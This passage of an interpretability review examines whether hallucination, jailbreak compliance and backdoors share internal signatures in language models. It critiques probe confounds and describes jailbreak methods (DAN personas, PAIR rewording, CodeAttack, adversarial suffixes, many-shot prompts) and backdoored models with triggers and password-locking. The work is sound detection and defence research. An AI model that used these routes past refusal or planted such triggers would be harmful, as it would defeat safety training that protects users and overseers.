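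Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, and usually above 95%. This shows that wording alone can separate the datasets, but not that the probes use the same words, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

A test with rewritten prompts gives better evidence. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The content was equally harmless both times, so the probes must have relied heavily on phrasing. They also responded to single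 words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Probes trained on more varied data do better. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary conversation, and tested each probe on a benchmark left out of its training. In a related test that left out one source of malicious prompts at a time, the AUROC was 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.96 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.74 for Gemma-4-12B. The first two figures make it unlikely that the probes learned only the quirks of one dataset. Part of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results may come from the measure, because AUROC reflects how well a probe ranks prompts, and a probe can rank them correctly but still put the cut-off between harmful and harmless in the wrong place.

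David and Fomin cite an earlier study by Fomin in which the AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on held-out datasets than on new prompts from familiar datasets. Fomin looked for shortcuts among SAE features that identified a prompt's dataset, but found that these features didn't cause the gap, so its cause remains unclear.

David and Fomin raised Gemma's transfer from 0.74 to 0.93 by ending every prompt with an instruction to classify it. The instruction aligned the directions for different sources of malicious prompts. Arbitrary classes worked almost as well on Llama, where an instruction to classify the input as A or B improved the average AUROC by 3.6 points, compared with 3.8 for malicious or benign. An instruction to read the message carefully had almost no effect on average, though it lowered the score on one dataset from 83 to 63. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects real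 harmfulness. Their results show that the agreement between directions from different datasets can depend on how researchers prompt the model before reading its activations.

### Length and labels in hallucination data

Hallucinated answers are often longer than correct ones outside HaluEval too. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions and found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35. Similar shares contained a digit: 71% of the hallucinated answers and 67% of the faithful ones.

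*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much existing detectors benefit from answer length, using answers by Llama and Mistral models to three sets of questions. One detector, EigenScore, uses activations to measure how consistent several answers to the same question are. The correlation between its scores and answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When the models saw a few example answers first, EigenScore had average AUROCs of 0.75 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral, while averaging the lengths of several answers gave 0.72 and 0.71. Another detector, semantic entropy, did somewhat better than length, at 0.77 and 0.73.

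The labels can also depend on length. Many studies label an answer as hallucinated if its overlap with a reference answer, measured by ROUGE, is too low. The references are usually short, so a long answer gets a low score even if it is correct. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual cut-off, whatever their accuracy. A detector that responds to length will therefore agree with these labels even if it does not detect errors. On one question set, EigenScore's AUROC for Mistral was 0.87 with ROUGE labels but 0.67 when a language model judged whether the answers were correct. The language model's judgments agreed with human judgments much better than the ROUGE labels did.

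Length can also have a real relationship with hallucination, because longer answers tend to make more claims. If each claim in an answer has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error and one with fifty has a 64% chance. Researchers who removed every effect of length would also remove this relationship. But it wouldn't be a common signature, because it can exist without any internal pattern that links hallucination to jailbreaks.

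Several recent detectors detect more than response length. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, while a probe of hidden activations had 0.894. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.881 when responses were divided into ten length groups and compared only within each group. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), the internal detector had an AUROC of at least 0.955 in every quarter of the length range. It fell to 0.865 in the longest tenth, but that estimate is rough because it is based on only 31 cases.

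*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also found that length didn't explain the performance of all the uncertainty measures it tested, on a dataset where the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. These three results make it unlikely that those detectors measure only length, but comparing responses within length groups doesn't control for writing style or for how unexpected the text is.

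### Controls that separate the failure from the data

The prompts in a matched pair differ in only one way. For the jailbreak example, researchers would need four prompts: the website request with and without the suffix, and the bomb request with and without it. Comparing the two website prompts isolates the suffix, and comparing the two prompts without a suffix isolates the harmful topic. If a "jailbreak" probe scores the website request with a suffix as highly as a successful attack, the probe is detecting suffixes.

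To build matched examples for hallucination, researchers can change a single fact in a correct answer, as the FACTOR benchmark does. But matching removes only the differences that the researchers thought of. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability beat the trained detector by 5 to 14 percentage points on FACTOR. An answer with one altered fact is usually less probable, so a probe could still succeed by detecting improbable text.

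The same study treats FACTOR as free of length effects because each wrong answer is a minimal edit of the right one. But choosing the shortest answer on FACTOR was right only 1% to 5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The correct answer may rarely be the shortest, in which case length would still be a clue. The low score could also come from ties, which the study's accuracy measure counts as errors. Testing how often the longest answer is right would help to settle this.

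Failed attacks make good normal cases for a jailbreak probe. In the notation used above, successful attacks contain s + c and failed ones contain c, so subtracting their averages leaves s. But failed attacks may also be shorter or clumsier than successful ones, and the subtraction would pick up those differences too. Researchers can avoid this by running the same attack many times with random sampling and comparing the runs in which the model complies with those in which it refuses. However, all the runs have identical activations up to the end of the prompt, so the probe has to read tokens in the reply, where it may only detect whether the model wrote "Sure" or "Sorry".

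Trigger words that have no effect can help show whether a probe detects a backdoor or only the word itself. The test prompts should include the trigger, such as "BadMagic", for both the poisoned model and a copy trained on the same data without the poison. If probes trained separately on the two models detect the trigger equally well, they are probably recognising only the word. Another check, within the poisoned model, is to replace the trigger with an equally rare word that has no planted effect.

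Testing on held-out datasets reveals patterns that occur in only one source. These datasets need new normal cases as well as new failing ones. They don't protect against a nuisance that occurs in every source, and the example with an AUROC of 0.84 showed that such a nuisance is enough to pass a transfer test.

To see what an analysis finds by chance, researchers can assign the labels "failing" and "normal" at random and repeat the whole analysis. With AbnorDetector's 65,536 values per prompt and only 800 jailbreak training prompts, a classifier could easily memorise random labels, but its accuracy on new prompts should then be about 50%. If all the failures share one normal group, the shuffled analysis must use a shared group too, and the baseline cosine is then about 0.5, not 0. Shuffling can't detect a length confound, because it breaks the labels' connection to length as well as to the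 failure.

### Crossing the failures with the methods

Psychologists have a more general way to separate what they measure from how they measure it. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test score reflects both a trait and a method, so researchers need at least two traits and two methods to separate their effects. They proposed measuring every trait with every method and putting all the correlations in one table.

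In one of their examples, a study of attitudes to authority in 57 people, most of the correlation between attitudes to fathers and to bosses came from measuring both by interview. That correlation was 0.64, but attitudes to fathers and to peers, who are not authorities, correlated at 0.65 in the interviews. The 0.64 was therefore weak evidence of a general attitude to authority. When one attitude came from the interview and the other from a checklist of traits, the correlations between attitudes to fathers and to bosses were only 0.08 and 0.19. The interview and checklist measures of attitudes to bosses correlated at −0.10.

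Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. That correlation should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods, and higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be similar for every method.

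For language models, the three failures can be the traits and two ways of building contrast sets can be the methods. Suppose the first method collects existing datasets, in which failing text is usually longer. In the second, an editor turns normal cases into failing ones of the same length, which leaves traces of editing in the failing text. Each failure then has two directions in the same model and layer, and each direction is the sum of three parts:

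d = g + s + c.

Here g is a signature common to all the failures, s is the part specific to one failure, and c is the part specific to one method. If all the parts are at right angles to each other and the squared lengths of g, s and c add up to 1, the cosine between two directions is the sum of the squared lengths of the parts they share.

In the first table, a common signature exists. The squared lengths are 0.4 for g, 0.4 for s and 0.2 for c.

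| Real signature | Hallucination, collected | Jailbreak, collected | Backdoor, collected | Hallucination, edited | Jailbreak, edited | Backdoor, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, collected | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Jailbreak, collected | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Backdoor, collected | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the second table, no common signature exists. The squared lengths are 0 for g, 0.4 for s and 0.6 for c.

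| Artifact | Hallucination, collected | Jailbreak, collected | Backdoor, collected | Hallucination, edited | Jailbreak, edited | Backdoor, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, collected | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak, collected | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Backdoor, collected | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The left halves of the tables are identical, so a team that used only collected datasets would find cosines of 0.6 between the failures in both cases and could not tell a real signature from an artifact. In the right halves, different failures whose data come from different methods have a cosine of 0.4 with a real signature but 0 with the artifact. The artifact also breaks one of Campbell and Fiske's requirements, because two directions for the same failure have a lower cosine (0.4) than directions for different failures built by the same method (0.6).

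Campbell and Fiske wanted to show that traits were distinct, so they treated high correlations between different traits as a bad sign. Someone looking for a common signature hopes for high correlations between different failures, but only when the failures are measured by different methods. Even those correlations can have another explanation, as Campbell and Fiske describe in a study of animals' drives. Hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, but at only 0.31 and 0.35 when he measured one with the wheel and the other with an obstruction box. The remaining correlation could mean that the drives are related, or that the two devices have something in common. Similarly, if failing text were longer under both methods, length alone could produce a cosine of 0.4 between different failures.

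Researchers can make the test harder to pass by reversing the nuisance between two collections. For example, the failing cases could be longer than the normal ones in the first collection and shorter in the second, which would reverse the sign of c. With the squared lengths used above, the cosine between different failures across the two collections would be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for the real signature and −0.6 for the artifact. This works only for nuisances that researchers have identified and can control.

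Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that raw correlations also include measurement error and that the original guidelines came with no significance tests. They recommend using several measures for each combination of trait and method, which here would mean several datasets for each combination of failure and method. Factor models that estimate traits and methods together are more exact in principle, but they often fail to give a usable solution, even on simulated data that fit their assumptions.

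Deciding what counts as a method is harder. Campbell and Fiske noted that one researcher's unwanted response style may be another's trait, so Marsh and colleagues give traits and methods equal standing in their analysis. Odd wording is a nuisance in a study of hallucination, but it is how many jailbreaks work. Removing it from the jailbreak data may remove part of the failure's cause, but researchers who leave it in have to show that any similarity to hallucination doesn't come from odd wording in the hallucination prompts.

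## Whether each failure has one signature of its own

Comparisons of hallucination, jailbreak compliance and backdoors usually start with one direction for each. That makes sense only if each failure has a single direction. If a model gets legal questions wrong through one mechanism and financial questions wrong through another, a direction learned from legal errors doesn't represent hallucination in general, and its angle to a jailbreak direction applies only to legal errors.

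Similarity within a failure is also a baseline for judging similarity between failures. Suppose a hallucination probe trained on legal questions has an AUROC of 0.55 on jailbreaks. If it also gets 0.55 on financial questions, the jailbreak score isn't evidence that the two failures are separate, because the probe does just as poorly on other hallucinations. If it gets 0.55 on financial questions and 0.80 on jailbreaks, something is probably wrong with the data, because two sets of hallucinations should have at least as much in common as a hallucination and a jailbreak.

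Even if a failure such as hallucination has several kinds with different signatures, one kind could still share a signature with another failure. For example, accepting a user's false premise might share a mechanism with complying with a harmful request, while getting a birthday wrong does not. The shared signature would then appear in only one kind of hallucination, and averaging over all kinds would dilute it.

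### Hallucination across subjects

The *H-Neurons* team found its neurons with general-knowledge questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether neurons found this way predict errors in other subjects. They gave five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of six datasets: general knowledge, case law, the sentiment of financial statements, school science, moral judgments and security flaws in computer code. They measured each neuron's contribution as its activity times the length of the vector it adds to the layer's output. For each subject, they then trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that made it rely on few neurons. The table shows each classifier's AUROC on every subject, averaged over the five models.

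| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

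The average is 0.783 when a classifier is tested on the subject it was trained on and 0.563 when it is tested on another. The gap was at least 0.16 in every model. Law and science are the exception, since classifiers trained on either do fairly well on the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects rely on structured logical reasoning. But these are also the only two datasets with multiple-choice questions, so the classifiers may have learned something about how models fail at multiple choice.

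The most extreme result comes from one model, Nemotron-Mini-4B, whose code classifier had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgments. In about four out of five pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, it rated the correct answer as more likely to be wrong. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons that predict errors in one subject can predict correct answers in another. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the test had only 66 cases. But the five models averaged 0.508 on this transfer, with values up to 0.662, so code classifiers don't generally reverse on moral judgments.

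The same classifier reached only 0.563 on code, so it may not have learned much about errors. Both tasks have two possible answers, and it could have learned which one the model was leaning towards. If Nemotron's mistakes were mostly false alarms in code and mostly missed wrongs in ethics, such a classifier would score far below 0.5 on moral judgments even if no neuron changed its role. Counting the errors separately for each answer would test this. Single results in the other direction are equally weak evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the general-knowledge classifier had an AUROC of 0.876 on moral judgments, higher than the classifier trained on them, but that test had only 26 cases.

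The study also can't separate the effects of subject and dataset. Each subject has only one dataset, so changing the subject also changes the format of the questions and answers and what counts as an error. Misjudging the sentiment of a financial statement, for example, is hardly a hallucination in Kalai and colleagues' sense. A second legal dataset with open questions would show how much of the 0.220 gap comes from law itself.

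Some of the gap may also arise because the classifier has to choose a few neurons among many that carry similar information. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their classifiers on the same data with different random seeds, the neurons in both selections made up, on average, 46.7% of those in at least one. At that rate, two selections of 100 neurons would share about 64, even with the same subject and questions.

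Changing the neurons' activity had almost no effect on how often the models made errors. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the activity by factors from 0 to 3 in three of the models, using 200 new questions per subject. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate within a subject by 0.19 percentage points, which was not significant. The *H-Neurons* experiment had found effects, but on behaviours such as accepting false premises, not on factual accuracy. These neurons may therefore help control how readily a model goes along with a user, but not whether its facts are right.

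### One edit for two kinds of hallucination

Other evidence suggests more overlap. A factuality error contradicts the world, while a faithfulness error contradicts the text or instructions given to the model, as in the Sherlock Holmes example. *Two Birds with One Stone* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) first shows that improving one kind of accuracy can worsen the other. It measures factuality with TruthfulQA and faithfulness with PDTB, which tests whether a model understands how events in a text relate to each other. TruthX, an existing method for improving factuality, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's TruthfulQA score from 57.6 to 63.6 but cut its PDTB score from 17.4 to 5.8. CAD, a method for improving faithfulness, raised the PDTB score to 20.0 but lowered the TruthfulQA score to 54.2.

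Their method, SPACE, trains probes on the output of every attention head, separately for each kind of error, and keeps only the heads that rank near the top for both. For each of these heads, it learns a direction from activations the two datasets share, then adds that direction as the model runs. In the same Llama model, this raised the TruthfulQA score to 67.1 and the PDTB score to 26.1. Both scores also rose in the other five models the team tested.

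The improvement is good evidence that one intervention can reduce both kinds of error, at least on these benchmarks, which also supplied SPACE's training data. It is weaker evidence for a shared cause, because an attention head outputs a vector of many numbers and can therefore carry two unrelated directions. SPACE did worse when the team edited every head on either list instead of only the heads on both, which suggests that the overlap matters. But the team also edited more heads in that test, and they found elsewhere that editing too many lowers the scores.

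Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that the shared region must exist, but it doesn't work. They treat factual activations and faithful activations as two sets, and assume that for any factual v and faithful u, the mixture

w = λv + (1 − λ)u, with λ between 0 and 1,

belongs to both sets. With λ = 1, the mixture is v itself, so every factual activation must already be faithful. With λ = 0, every faithful activation must be factual. The assumption therefore makes the two sets identical, which leaves nothing to prove and would also rule out the trade-off that motivated the method.

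The findings of SPACE and the neuron study are compatible because the edit is fitted to both of its benchmarks, while each detector is trained on only one dataset. The edit may therefore improve both benchmarks even if the detectors fail to transfer among six datasets. Neither study provides a single direction that could represent hallucination in a comparison with other failures.

### Different jailbreaks, different routes past refusal

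The early evidence on jailbreaks pointed to a shared mechanism. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery studied many types of jailbreak on four chat models that are now old, including Vicuna 13B. The types included asking the model to play Machiavelli, splitting a request into pieces, forbidding the model to apologise and appending a string of odd characters. For each type, they averaged the difference in activations between harmful requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. They then subtracted the resulting vector at a middle layer while the model read jailbreaks that had previously succeeded.

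A vector from one type of jailbreak worked against the other types. On average, the success rate fell from 100% to below 14% for every vector in every model, and often to zero. A random vector of the same length left it between 57% and 71%. Adding the jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests made the models comply in 27% to 93% of cases, compared with 0% to 19% for random vectors. The vectors also resembled one another, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

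However, every vector is measured from the same plain request, and a shared reference group can produce cosines of about 0.5 even between unrelated groups. The steering result has a similar weakness, because subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activation back towards that of the plain request, which the model refuses. Any vector measured from the plain request could have some of the same effect, even if the jailbreaks had nothing else in common. Researchers could check this by building vectors from prompts that wrap the request in unusual text but that the model still refuses.

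Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the activation's similarity to a harmfulness direction by the end of the prompt. But the size of the drop didn't match the success rate. On Qwen1.5 14B, a role-play as an "evil confidant" succeeded 97% of the time with a fairly small drop, so Ball and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

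*HARC* measures harmfulness and refusal separately. It takes the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's request and the refusal direction from the template tokens that follow. Both come from comparing the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so different data can't explain why they differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles at layer 27.

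Three kinds of attack produced different patterns at layer 27 before the model wrote anything. DAN, which gives the model a persona without rules, left the harmfulness signal high and suppressed the refusal direction. PAIR, which rewords a request until it works, suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal direction. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both. The PAIR result fits poorly with the paper's claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, because these prompts succeeded while that direction was active.

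The patterns became more alike once the model began to answer. Activations during DAN and PAIR replies resembled those during ordinary harmful text, with strong harmfulness and refusal signals. Both signals were weaker during CodeAttack replies. The model apparently represented its own answer as harmful but kept writing it.

The choice of layer therefore affects the number of signatures researchers find. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions lie close to a single axis at layer 12, whether they come from the prompt or the reply, but are distinct at layer 27. This may also explain why Ball and colleagues, who steered at the middle layer, found a shared component, though they used other models. Training can also change the geometry. Fine-tuning that made harmful prompts activate both directions together cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama-3.1-8B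 and Qwen-2.5-7B.

Other jailbreak signatures may be unrelated to refusal. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* that jailbreak and ordinary prompts produce distinct internal patterns even in base models such as GPT-J, which had no safety training. Such a model has no safeguards to circumvent, so these patterns probably reflect the text of the attacks. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer that separates the prompts well doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak.

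### Shared weights for harmful answers

The strongest evidence of unity comes from what happens after an attack has got past refusal. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model needs to write a harmful answer. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and gave each weight W the score

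W × ∂L/∂W,

where L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes L by roughly minus this score, so a negative score means that the weight makes the harmful answer more likely. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, sparing any that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, which is about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

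The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers under most attacks. When the attack added a suffix of odd characters, Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness score fell from 0.281 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the attack combined translated requests with role-play, the score fell by more than 99% in all three models tested. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

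The same weights also matter for different kinds of harm. Orgad and colleagues pruned weights identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, and tested the model on another, such as hate speech, after removing prompts that involved both. Harmful answers fell substantially for almost every pair. Weights identified from different kinds of harm overlapped considerably, but they barely overlapped with those identified from trivia questions.

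The many-shot jailbreak was partly an exception. Its prompt begins with a long series of invented exchanges in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. With 16 such exchanges, the pruned Llama scored 0.245 and the original 0.218, so pruning didn't help. With 256, the pruned model scored 0.239 and the original 0.425. The two pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 throughout. Llama may have a second way to produce harmful text, by continuing a pattern in the prompt.

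The compact set of weights seems to come from safety training. Orgad and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, disabling refusal so that it couldn't account for the results. With the same limit on lost trivia accuracy, pruning reduced harmful output by 38.5% after the stage in which the model learns from example answers, and by 94.1% after the next stage, in which it learns to prefer some answers to others. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no such separation. A common signature involving these weights might therefore exist only in models trained to be safe.

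Pruning also shows that this unity has limits. With refusal bypassed, the pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, and removing the weights for refusal left harmful generation intact. When the team applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, pruning the weights for correct trivia answers lowered harmful output roughly in proportion, so factual recall can't be removed as cleanly. Because this test targeted correct answers, it provides little evidence about whether hallucinations have weights of their own.

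Fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. This emergent misalignment depends on weights other than those behind harmful answers. Pruning the harmful-answer weights before fine-tuning didn't prevent it, but pruning weights identified from the misaligned answers reduced it, often even when the fine-tuning used another topic. The abstract of the conference version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, argues that the compactness of the harmful-answer weights explains emergent misalignment, but the first pruning result counts against this. That result also means that two models can give equally harmful answers for different internal reasons.

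Jailbreaks thus seem to get past refusal in different ways but rely on many of the same weights to produce the answer. A detector applied to the prompt and one applied to the reply may support opposite conclusions about whether jailbreaks have a single signature, so any comparison with hallucination should test both.

### Five features in seven backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, make the most direct case for a single signature within one failure. Their main experiments used seven backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B:

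- Jailbreak: the model complies with harmful requests.
- Watching: it writes "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".
- Password-locking: it refuses to help unless the prompt contains a password.
- Refusal: it refuses harmless requests.
- Country: it gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a particular country.
- Sentiment-LoRA: it mislabels the sentiment of a review.
- Sentiment-BadEdit: it makes the same mistake, but the attacker edited the model's weights directly.

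The attackers in the first six cases used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone.

To find the features involved, the researchers ran the clean model and a backdoored version on the same 100 triggered prompts. A sparse autoencoder split the activations into about 65,000 SAE features. For feature i, with strength zᵢ, they calculated

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model).

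Both models get identical text, so the trigger words alone can't produce a difference between them. This improves on detectors that compare prompts with and without a trigger. But the backdoored model has had fine-tuning that the clean model hasn't, and Δ includes every effect of that fine-tuning on these prompts.

The team listed the ten features that changed most for each of the jailbreak, watching and password-locking backdoors. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. If the lists were random, each pair would share 10 × 10 / 65,000 ≈ 0.0015 features on average, and the three pairs together would share about 0.005. The observed overlap is about a thousand times that.

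That baseline is much too low, because some features are far more likely than others to reach the top ten. If one feature is active on every prompt with a strength of 20, and another is active on one prompt in a hundred with a strength of 5, their averages are 20 and 0.05. Fine-tuning that makes both 10% stronger raises the first average by 2 and the second by 0.005. Since Mahmoud and colleagues rank features by the raw size of the change, almost any fine-tuning will put strong, frequently active features at the top.

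Suppose only 50 features are active enough to compete for a place. Each would then have a 20% chance of being on any one list, and the expected number on at least two lists would be

50 × (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³) = 5.2,

about the number that the study found. The figure of 50 is invented, but it shows that the overlap could be unremarkable. The lists for watching and password-locking also came from the same collection of school maths problems, so features that respond to maths had an advantage on both. Dividing each change by the feature's usual variation would give rare features a fairer chance. A better baseline would come from fine-tuning several models on unrelated harmless tasks and counting how many features their lists share.

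### What the shared features control

Steering is stronger evidence than the overlap. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage reduction in the attack's success when the team subtracted the feature on triggered prompts. The second is the percentage of clean prompts on which adding the feature produced the target behaviour. The features came from the first three backdoors, and the team used the other four to test whether the features transfer.

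| Feature | Jailbreak | Watching | Password-locking | Refusal | Country | Sentiment-LoRA | Sentiment-BadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
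| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

Some of these effects are large, and they extend to backdoors that weren't used to choose the features. Subtracting F33881 almost eliminated the sentiment backdoor made with LoRA and greatly weakened the country backdoor. But no feature works on all of them. F3459 stopped the jailbreak and watching backdoors but had no effect on the refusal backdoor. The results look more like several overlapping influences than a single switch.

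The team didn't steer with random features for comparison, so some of the effects could come from disrupting the model. Random vectors alone stopped 29% to 43% of the jailbreaks that Ball and colleagues tested. Disruption can't easily explain the whole table, because the same feature often suppressed one backdoor and left another untouched. It more plausibly explains the sentiment results on clean prompts, where a disrupted model choosing between two labels will often pick the attacker's label by chance.

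The effects on the weight-edited backdoor were much weaker. The best feature reduced its success by 42%, and the other four by 3% to 22%. The success of the LoRA version of the same sentiment attack fell by 96%, so how the attacker planted the backdoor seems to matter. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that weight editing also uses other mechanisms.

Another exception was an inductive backdoor, which a model learns by generalising from a pattern in its training data. The training examples linked the year 2027 with Israeli content. When an unrelated question carried a 2027 date, the model favoured Israel in its answer, for example by naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency. The five shared features did not respond strongly to this behaviour or reliably control it. Two other features did both, and they were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

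A trigger usually causes the failure, but in password-locking it restores normal behaviour, and the model misbehaves without it. Adding four of the five features on prompts without the password unlocked the model in 83% to 100% of cases, while subtracting any of them on prompts with the password had no effect. Adding the features makes other models misbehave but makes this one work properly, so on a general factor of failure they would have the opposite sign for password-locking.

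Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the features switch a model between modes of behaviour. Several of the features may instead make the model more willing to answer. That would explain why adding them unlocked the password-locked model and produced harmful answers but rarely produced refusals. It wouldn't explain why subtracting F25828 eliminated the refusal backdoor, so the features probably don't all do the same thing.

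The team also removed the five feature directions during training to see whether a backdoor would still form. In Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak backdoor's success rate was 95% after ordinary fine-tuning but 3% with the directions removed. For the country backdoor, the rates were 89% and 2%. Removing the directions also worked for many backdoors in other models, though in Gemma-3-4B the country backdoor's success rate only fell from 32% to 29%. These results strengthen the case that the directions help LoRA backdoors form, but removing an equal number of random directions would be a useful comparison here too.

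### Detecting a backdoor with another backdoor's features

The team trained detection classifiers on the ten features that changed most in the jailbreak backdoor, then tested them on the others without retraining. They repeated this in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Each model has its own autoencoder, so the classifiers for different models use different features. Success in all six would show that the method works in each model, but not that the models share the five features found in Qwen3-8B.

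The average AUROCs ranged from 0.601 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.807 in Gemma-3-12B. These averages somewhat overstate transfer because they include the jailbreak backdoor the classifiers were trained on. Without it, they range from 0.558 to 0.792. The averages also use whichever of two classifier types did better in each model. In Llama, the other type averaged 0.535 and had an AUROC of 0.211 on the watching backdoor. On the weight-edited backdoor, the AUROC was 0.523, little better than guessing. That backdoor was tested only in Qwen3-8B and is not included in that model's average.

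In the detection test, each clean prompt was a triggered prompt with the trigger removed, so a classifier could succeed just by detecting an odd phrase, as Melo and colleagues' detector may have done. The comparison of models avoided this problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not test a model trained to respond harmlessly to a trigger, which would be the most informative control. For example, they could use the same LoRA settings to teach a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in French whenever a certain phrase appears. If the same five features changed, they would indicate a learned response to a trigger, whether or not that response is a failure. The password-locking results already suggest this, because the trigger in those models switches the failure off. A detector based on such features could still help find backdoors, but there would be little reason to expect it to recognise hallucinations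 or ordinary jailbreaks, in which nobody has trained the model to respond to a trigger.

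## Whether signatures overlap between failures

In *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit argument that two of the failures share a mechanism. They had noticed that defences against hallucination also stopped some jailbreaks, and defences against jailbreaks reduced some hallucinations. To explain this, they describe both failures as optimization problems and argue that the two behave alike.

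### Hallucination and jailbreaks as optimization problems

A loss is a number that an optimization procedure tries to make as small as possible. For jailbreaks, Jin and colleagues use the loss behind GCG, the attack that searches for a suffix of odd characters:

L_jailbreak = −log p(y* | prompt),

where y* is the harmful reply that the attacker wants. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to give that reply.

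For hallucination, they start from the idea that a model goes wrong when it attends to the wrong tokens. The attention weight Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that output token i gives to input token j. They choose a target position t and define

L_hallucination = Σᵢ (−log Aᵢₜ + λ Σⱼ log Aᵢⱼ),

where the inner sum covers every token except the target. The loss falls as attention to the target rises and as attention to the other tokens shrinks, and λ sets how much the other tokens matter.

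This loss does not measure truth, so lowering it may cause a hallucination if the target token is irrelevant to the question, or prevent one if the target is the most important word in the prompt.

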